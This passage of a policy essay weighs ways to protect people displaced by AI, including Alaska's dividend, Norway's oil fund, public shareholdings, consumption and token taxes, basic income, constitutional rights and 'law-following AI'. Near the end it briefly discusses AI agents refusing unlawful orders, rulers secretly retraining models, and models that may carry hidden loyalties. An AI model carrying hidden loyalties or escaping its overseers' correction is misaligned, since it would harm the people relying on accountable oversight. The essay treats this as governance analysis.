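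| 2021 | $1,114 | None | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $2,622 | $662 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,404 | $298 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |

The old formula for Alaska's dividend is still in state law, but legislators no longer follow it. It would have paid about $2,300 in 2017 (Anchorage Daily News, 2017) and about $3,800 in 2025 (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*). Governor Mike Dunleavy put the full amount in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it every time (Sabbatini, 2026, *First the House budget had no PFD*).

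The savings mostly paid for public services. Since 2018 legislators have used the fund's earnings both to help balance the budget and to pay dividends. In 2026 the full dividend of about $3,650 would have cost $2.4 billion in a budget of roughly $13 billion, according to Sabbatini's *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*. Alaska has no personal income tax, so cutting the dividend worked like a tax of the same size on everyone. A family of four, rich or poor, received about $9,800 less than under the formula.

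Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?* claims that dividends are now higher in election years. Total payments since 2016 have averaged $1,633 in election years and $1,226 in other years, but most of that gap comes from 2022, when oil prices were high. Without 2022, the gap is $77.

Alaska's constitution protected the state's savings much better than the dividend formula protected payments to residents. Legislators may not spend the fund's principal, and the fund had grown to $83 billion by 2025. They also need a three-quarters vote in both chambers to draw on the state's main budget reserve, but only a simple majority to cut the dividend. Within a decade the dividend had fallen to about a quarter of the amount set by the formula, even though Alaskans had votes and jobs throughout.

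### Norway's fund

Norway's parliament spends part of the country's oil fund each year through the national budget, but pays nothing from it directly to individuals. At the end of 2025 the fund held 21,268 billion kroner, according to the Norwegian government, or about $380,000 for every resident. *The Revised National Budget* puts spending from the fund at 579 billion kroner in 2026, which is about $10,000 per resident and 2.7% of the fund. The fund pays for roughly 27% of the central government's budget.

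A Norwegian politician who wanted to divert this money would have to cut services or raise taxes, which would upset far more people than reducing a bonus. Several institutions also share control. The finance ministry sets the investment strategy, parliament endorses the main decisions, and the central bank chooses investments independently.

Norway has a guideline that limits spending from its oil fund over time to the return the government expects after inflation. In the 2018 budget, the government lowered its estimate of that return from 4% to 3%, which also lowered its spending limit. Norway's politicians therefore tightened their own rule, while Alaska's legislators abandoned their formula when money was short. But Norway also had much more money per person and broad agreement between parties, so its politicians had less reason to break the rule.

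The guideline is a political agreement that a later parliament could drop. Other rules for the fund have changed quickly. On 4 November 2025 parliament asked for a review of the fund's ethical investment rules, and three days later the finance ministry adopted temporary ones. Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, reports a debate about adding a spending rule, because Norway increasingly relies on a fund that could suddenly lose value.

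### Whether property outlasts power

Individuals could also own shares in AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood discuss "universal basic capital", which would give everyone such a stake. Shareholders would not need an employer to receive dividends, and nobody would have to vote for the payments each year. But shares are legal claims, which powerful people could ignore or weaken.

Many shareholders with little power, such as children and frail pensioners, already collect dividends, because a company must normally pay the same amount on every share of the same kind. It could not openly cheat them without cheating its richest investors too. Displaced people would therefore be safest if they held the same kind of shares as the owners of AI companies, since special shares for the poor would be easier to cancel.

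A company can also reduce a shareholder's stake without taking any shares away. If someone owns one of 100 shares and the company sells 900 new ones cheaply to insiders, that person's stake falls from 1% to 0.1%. Courts can stop such deals, but only if the courts are independent and the shareholder can afford a lawyer or join others who can.

Governments have seized property from owners with too little political power to stop them. Although people of Asian descent ran much of Uganda's trade, Idi Amin expelled tens of thousands of them in 1972 and gave their businesses to others. Governments also took over the oilfields of rich foreign companies in the 1970s. Property rights therefore do not reliably protect an identifiable group whose property a government wants to take, although they may hold for centuries when no government tries to take it.

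People can also lose their stake by selling it. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many poor Russians sold theirs for very little, and a few businessmen ended up controlling much of the country's industry, partly through later insider deals. A rule against selling would prevent people from losing their stake this way, but they couldn't use their shares to raise money in an emergency.

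### Taxing companies in shares

A government could build up a public fund by having companies pay a tax in shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for such a tax on companies that make generative AI. If a company handed over 5% of its shares, the public would own 5% of its future profits, including those it reported in low-tax countries. But the government would need legal power over the parent company, so few countries could do this alone.

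Korinek and Lockwood see early public ownership as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares earn little, but people keep their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should become valuable just as revenue from taxes on wages disappears. Buying early is also cheaper. A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company costs $50 billion, but the same stake would cost $500 billion after the company had grown tenfold.

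Companies could instead sign windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises to share exceptional profits. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned the rest to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company. That stake may be very valuable, but the change shows that a company can renegotiate its promise before the windfall arrives.

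### What governments could tax

Korinek and Lockwood work out how much a government could raise by taxing wages as AI replaces workers. If *s* is the share of output that workers earn, the most it can raise, as a share of output, is

*s / (1 + ε × s)*

Here *ε* measures how strongly people cut back on work when taxes rise. The table uses an *ε* of 0.5.

| Workers' share of output | Tax rate that raises most | Revenue as a share of output |
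|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

All American taxes now raise about 25% of output. If workers earned only a tenth of output, even a 95% tax on wages would raise just 9.5%. Revenue could still grow in dollars, since 9.5% of an economy ten times larger would be almost four times what the United States raises now. But wage taxes would reach very little of the new wealth.

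Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxes to consumption, which people pay for out of wages, profits and savings. They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all American taxes. It would not discourage saving, because people would pay the same rate whenever they spent their money. Governments could also tax income from land, radio frequencies and monopolies heavily without discouraging useful investment, if they could distinguish that income from ordinary returns.

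A consumption tax fails if the owners of AI already have all they want and reinvest nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood therefore propose that governments eventually tax AI capital. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

Suppose AI capital is worth $100 trillion and would grow by 20% a year without tax. A 4% tax, applied after each year's growth, would raise $4.8 trillion in the first year, and the stock would still grow by about 15% a year. A 20% tax would raise $24 trillion in the first year, but the stock would shrink by 4% a year. From the tenth year on, the lower tax would raise more each year. The 4% figure depends on the model's assumptions, and a more realistic version gives about 11%.

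The calculation also assumes a government that wants to help its people. If rulers no longer needed those people, they could collect the tax and keep the money, as Equatorial Guinea's government has done with oil revenue. A well-designed tax can make support affordable, but it does not commit rulers to providing it.

### The token tax

*Position*, the 2026 paper on token taxes, proposes taxing the use of AI. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. A 10% tax would add ten cents to a customer's $1 bill. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, even if the data centre and the company's profits were elsewhere.

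*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) examines which taxes can raise money from AI income when the owners live abroad. If a foreign company sold $100 million of AI services in Greece and reported its $60 million profit in a low-tax country, a Greek tax on profits might raise nothing, but a 10% tax on sales would raise $10 million.

Tax officials cannot easily count tokens themselves, so *Position* would have cloud companies check the numbers in up to three stages:

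1. They estimate usage from outside the model, using their own records.
2. If that fails, they charge a standard amount based on the average for that type of model.
3. If that also fails, the AI company must open its system to auditors.

The first two methods do not yet work well enough, so governments would have to rely on the third. An AI company might hide some of the tokens a model uses while working out its answer, or secretly switch to a cheaper model. A customer could avoid the tax by running a free model on its own computers. Governments would need an international register of advanced chips, or monitoring built into the chips, to catch this. The entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that such a tax would make foreign models more attractive and create a system for monitoring people's use of AI.

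Other governments could also force a country to drop the tax. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital companies, so *Position* suggests that groups of countries act together.

The token tax would probably be too small to support displaced people. It exempts businesses, so a factory run entirely by AI would pay nothing on its tokens. If American consumers spent $100 billion a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise $37 per adult per year. *Position* argues that revenue from a token tax would be steadier than revenue from a tax on computing, because improvements can halve the computing a task needs without changing the number of tokens. But the tax it proposes is a percentage of the bill, so revenue would also fall if cheaper computing lowered the price of each token. A general consumption tax, which also covers what the factory sells, would raise much more.

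*Position* recommends that governments pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could take effect only once AI profits passed a threshold, to avoid slowing the industry. Passing it early is sensible because it would then continue by default, as Social Security does. But legislators can ignore a law without repealing it, as they did with Alaska's formula.

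### Basic income

A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no requirement to work. Combined with a flat tax, it redistributes a lot of income. If average income were $60,000 and a 25% tax funded the payments, everyone would receive $15,000. Someone with no other income would keep all of it, someone on $60,000 would break even, and someone on $200,000 would pay $35,000 more than they received.

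Most people earn less than the average because a few earn so much more, so a majority would gain from the payment and have a reason to defend it. A benefit only for displaced people would have fewer defenders at first. Bell and Korinek also warn against requiring people to work for their benefits when there are too few jobs. Korinek and Lockwood cite research suggesting that work requirements make sense only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as social contact or political stability.

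A universal payment can lose value without anyone repealing it. In 2010 Iran began paying almost all its people 455,000 rials a month each to make up for cuts to fuel and food subsidies. The payments were worth more than a quarter of a typical household's income. The government left the amount unchanged for more than a decade while prices rose many times over, so the payment became almost worthless. A basic income that rose automatically with prices would prevent this, and one that rose with output would also let people share in growth.

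### Constitutional rights and courts

Many constitutions promise health care, education or social security. In *Rights without Resources*, Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg (2017) found that countries that adopted rights to education or health care did not then spend measurably more on them. However, Hiroaki Matsuura (2013) studied 157 countries and found that a constitutional right to health was associated with fewer infant and child deaths, especially in democracies.

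Both findings could be true if courts change how governments use money rather than how much they spend. In 2002, for example, South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the government to widen access to nevirapine, a drug that helps stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. The manufacturer had already offered the drug free, but the government was supplying it at only a few sites. Countries that adopt a right to health may also be improving care for other reasons, so Matsuura's result is not firm proof that the right saved lives.

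Germany offers better evidence that courts can protect people who have no vote. Asylum seekers there could not vote, and the law barred new arrivals from working for months. In 2012 the Constitutional Court ruled that their benefits were too low for a dignified life. Parliament had not raised them since 1993, although prices had risen by more than 30%. The court ordered an immediate increase, from about €225 to about €336 a month for a single adult, and the government complied.

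A government that controls parliament can change a court's powers and membership instead of accepting its rulings. In 1995 Hungary's Constitutional Court blocked parts of an austerity programme. In 2010 it struck down a retroactive tax, and the government responded by limiting the court's power to review tax and budget laws, then added more judges. A new constitution, in force from 2012, replaced the right to social security with a promise that the state would "strive" to provide it. Hungary had competitive elections when this happened, and its people's work had not lost its value.

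Constitutional rights can therefore protect a powerless group from neglect by a government that obeys its courts, but they offer much less protection from a government determined to escape them. Requiring large majorities in several separate elections would make a constitution harder to change, but it would also make the constitution's mistakes harder to correct.

### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine doubt that legal protections would last, because the incentives that undermine them would remain. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they point to earlier technologies that changed who held power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons. Iron was easier to find, which let rulers arm large armies of ordinary people, and economic inequality then fell. Drago and Laine want people to develop AI that, like iron, spreads power more widely.

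Their plan has three parts. The first is to protect the world against AI catastrophes, such as engineered diseases, because fear of these leads governments to put AI under central control. The second is to spread AI widely, at first as tools that help people work and later as systems that serve individual users. The third is to strengthen democratic institutions. If it worked, ordinary people could still start businesses and compete with the powerful, so they would keep some leverage and depend less on promises.

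Giving everyone a copy of an AI system would help them earn a living from work only while they could add something to what the AI does alone. Suppose an AI system can do a task for $1. A person using the same system would have to charge $1 plus something for their time, and a customer would pay the extra only if that person improved the result. People might do so for years through local knowledge or personal trust. But if AI eventually does these things better too, having a copy would not make people useful. Owning the computers it runs on would still bring in an income, but from property rather than work.

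Korinek and Lockwood similarly conclude, from research by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, that taxes and subsidies can steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but that this stops being effective once labour has lost most of its value. Drago and Laine's plan is therefore better at giving people time than at protecting them after full automation. That time could matter a great deal, because people could use it to set up protections that do not depend on their work.

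Spreading AI widely could also give more people dangerous abilities, so Drago and Laine want stronger defences first. If those defences came late, governments would have a strong argument for taking control back.

### AI that upholds the law

Developers could also build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as some soldiers do. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. They worry most about agents working for governments, since a ruler could otherwise replace reluctant officials with obedient AI agents. Such a system could protect people without leverage because its protection would not depend on what they could offer in return.

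The weakness of relying on AI systems to refuse orders is that someone controls their training. Twenty commanders must each decide whether to obey, but 20 copies of one AI system will probably make the same decision. A ruler who secretly retrained that system could remove every refusal at once. Using systems from several independent developers would reduce this risk, as would requiring courts, parliament and outside experts to all approve changes to the systems that police and armies use. The experts would need access to the systems, since developers cannot yet prove that a model has no hidden loyalties.

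Obeying the law also does not always protect people. Poll taxes were legal in Mississippi in 1900, and an AI official that followed state law would have turned away voters who had not paid. A ruler with a majority in parliament could change the law and then rely on machines to enforce it.

Drago and Laine's long-term aim is to align AI with individual users, which could give displaced people some protection. A person's own AI system could help them claim benefits, challenge a decision in court or organise with others. But a company or government that controlled the computers it ran on could switch it off, so users would need legal rights to the service or their own hardware.

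### What has to come first

The table rates how far each arrangement depends on people continuing to have leverage.

| Arrangement | Need for continuing leverage | How powerful people could end it | Set up before leverage is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective elections | Medium | Outspend voters or change the voting rules | Yes |
| Human police, soldiers and judges | High, because their work is itself leverage | Replace them with machines | Yes |
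| Public wealth fund | Medium with constitutional protection, high without it | Divert the income or amend the constitution | Yes |
| Shares that individuals own | Medium | Seize them or issue new ones to insiders | Yes |
| Taxes on consumption or AI, including token taxes | High | Repeal them or move AI abroad | Preferably |
| Basic income | High | Repeal it or let inflation erode it | Preferably |
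| Constitutional social rights | Medium | Take over the courts or change the constitution | Yes |
| Spreading AI to keep people useful | High, because it works by preserving leverage | Restrict access or build AI that needs no human help | Yes |
| AI that upholds the law | Low if nobody can retrain it alone, high otherwise | Retrain it, replace it or change the law | Yes |

The most urgent arrangements are limits on automated police and armies and shared control over how developers train the AI that governments use, because a ruler with obedient machines could cancel every other arrangement in the table. Public and private shareholdings also need to start early, while shares are cheaper and their future value is uncertain. Constitutional changes usually need large majorities, which are easier to assemble while most voters still have jobs but think they might lose them. The size of a basic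 income and the exact tax rates can wait, as long as people can still vote for them and governments have already built a system to collect the money.
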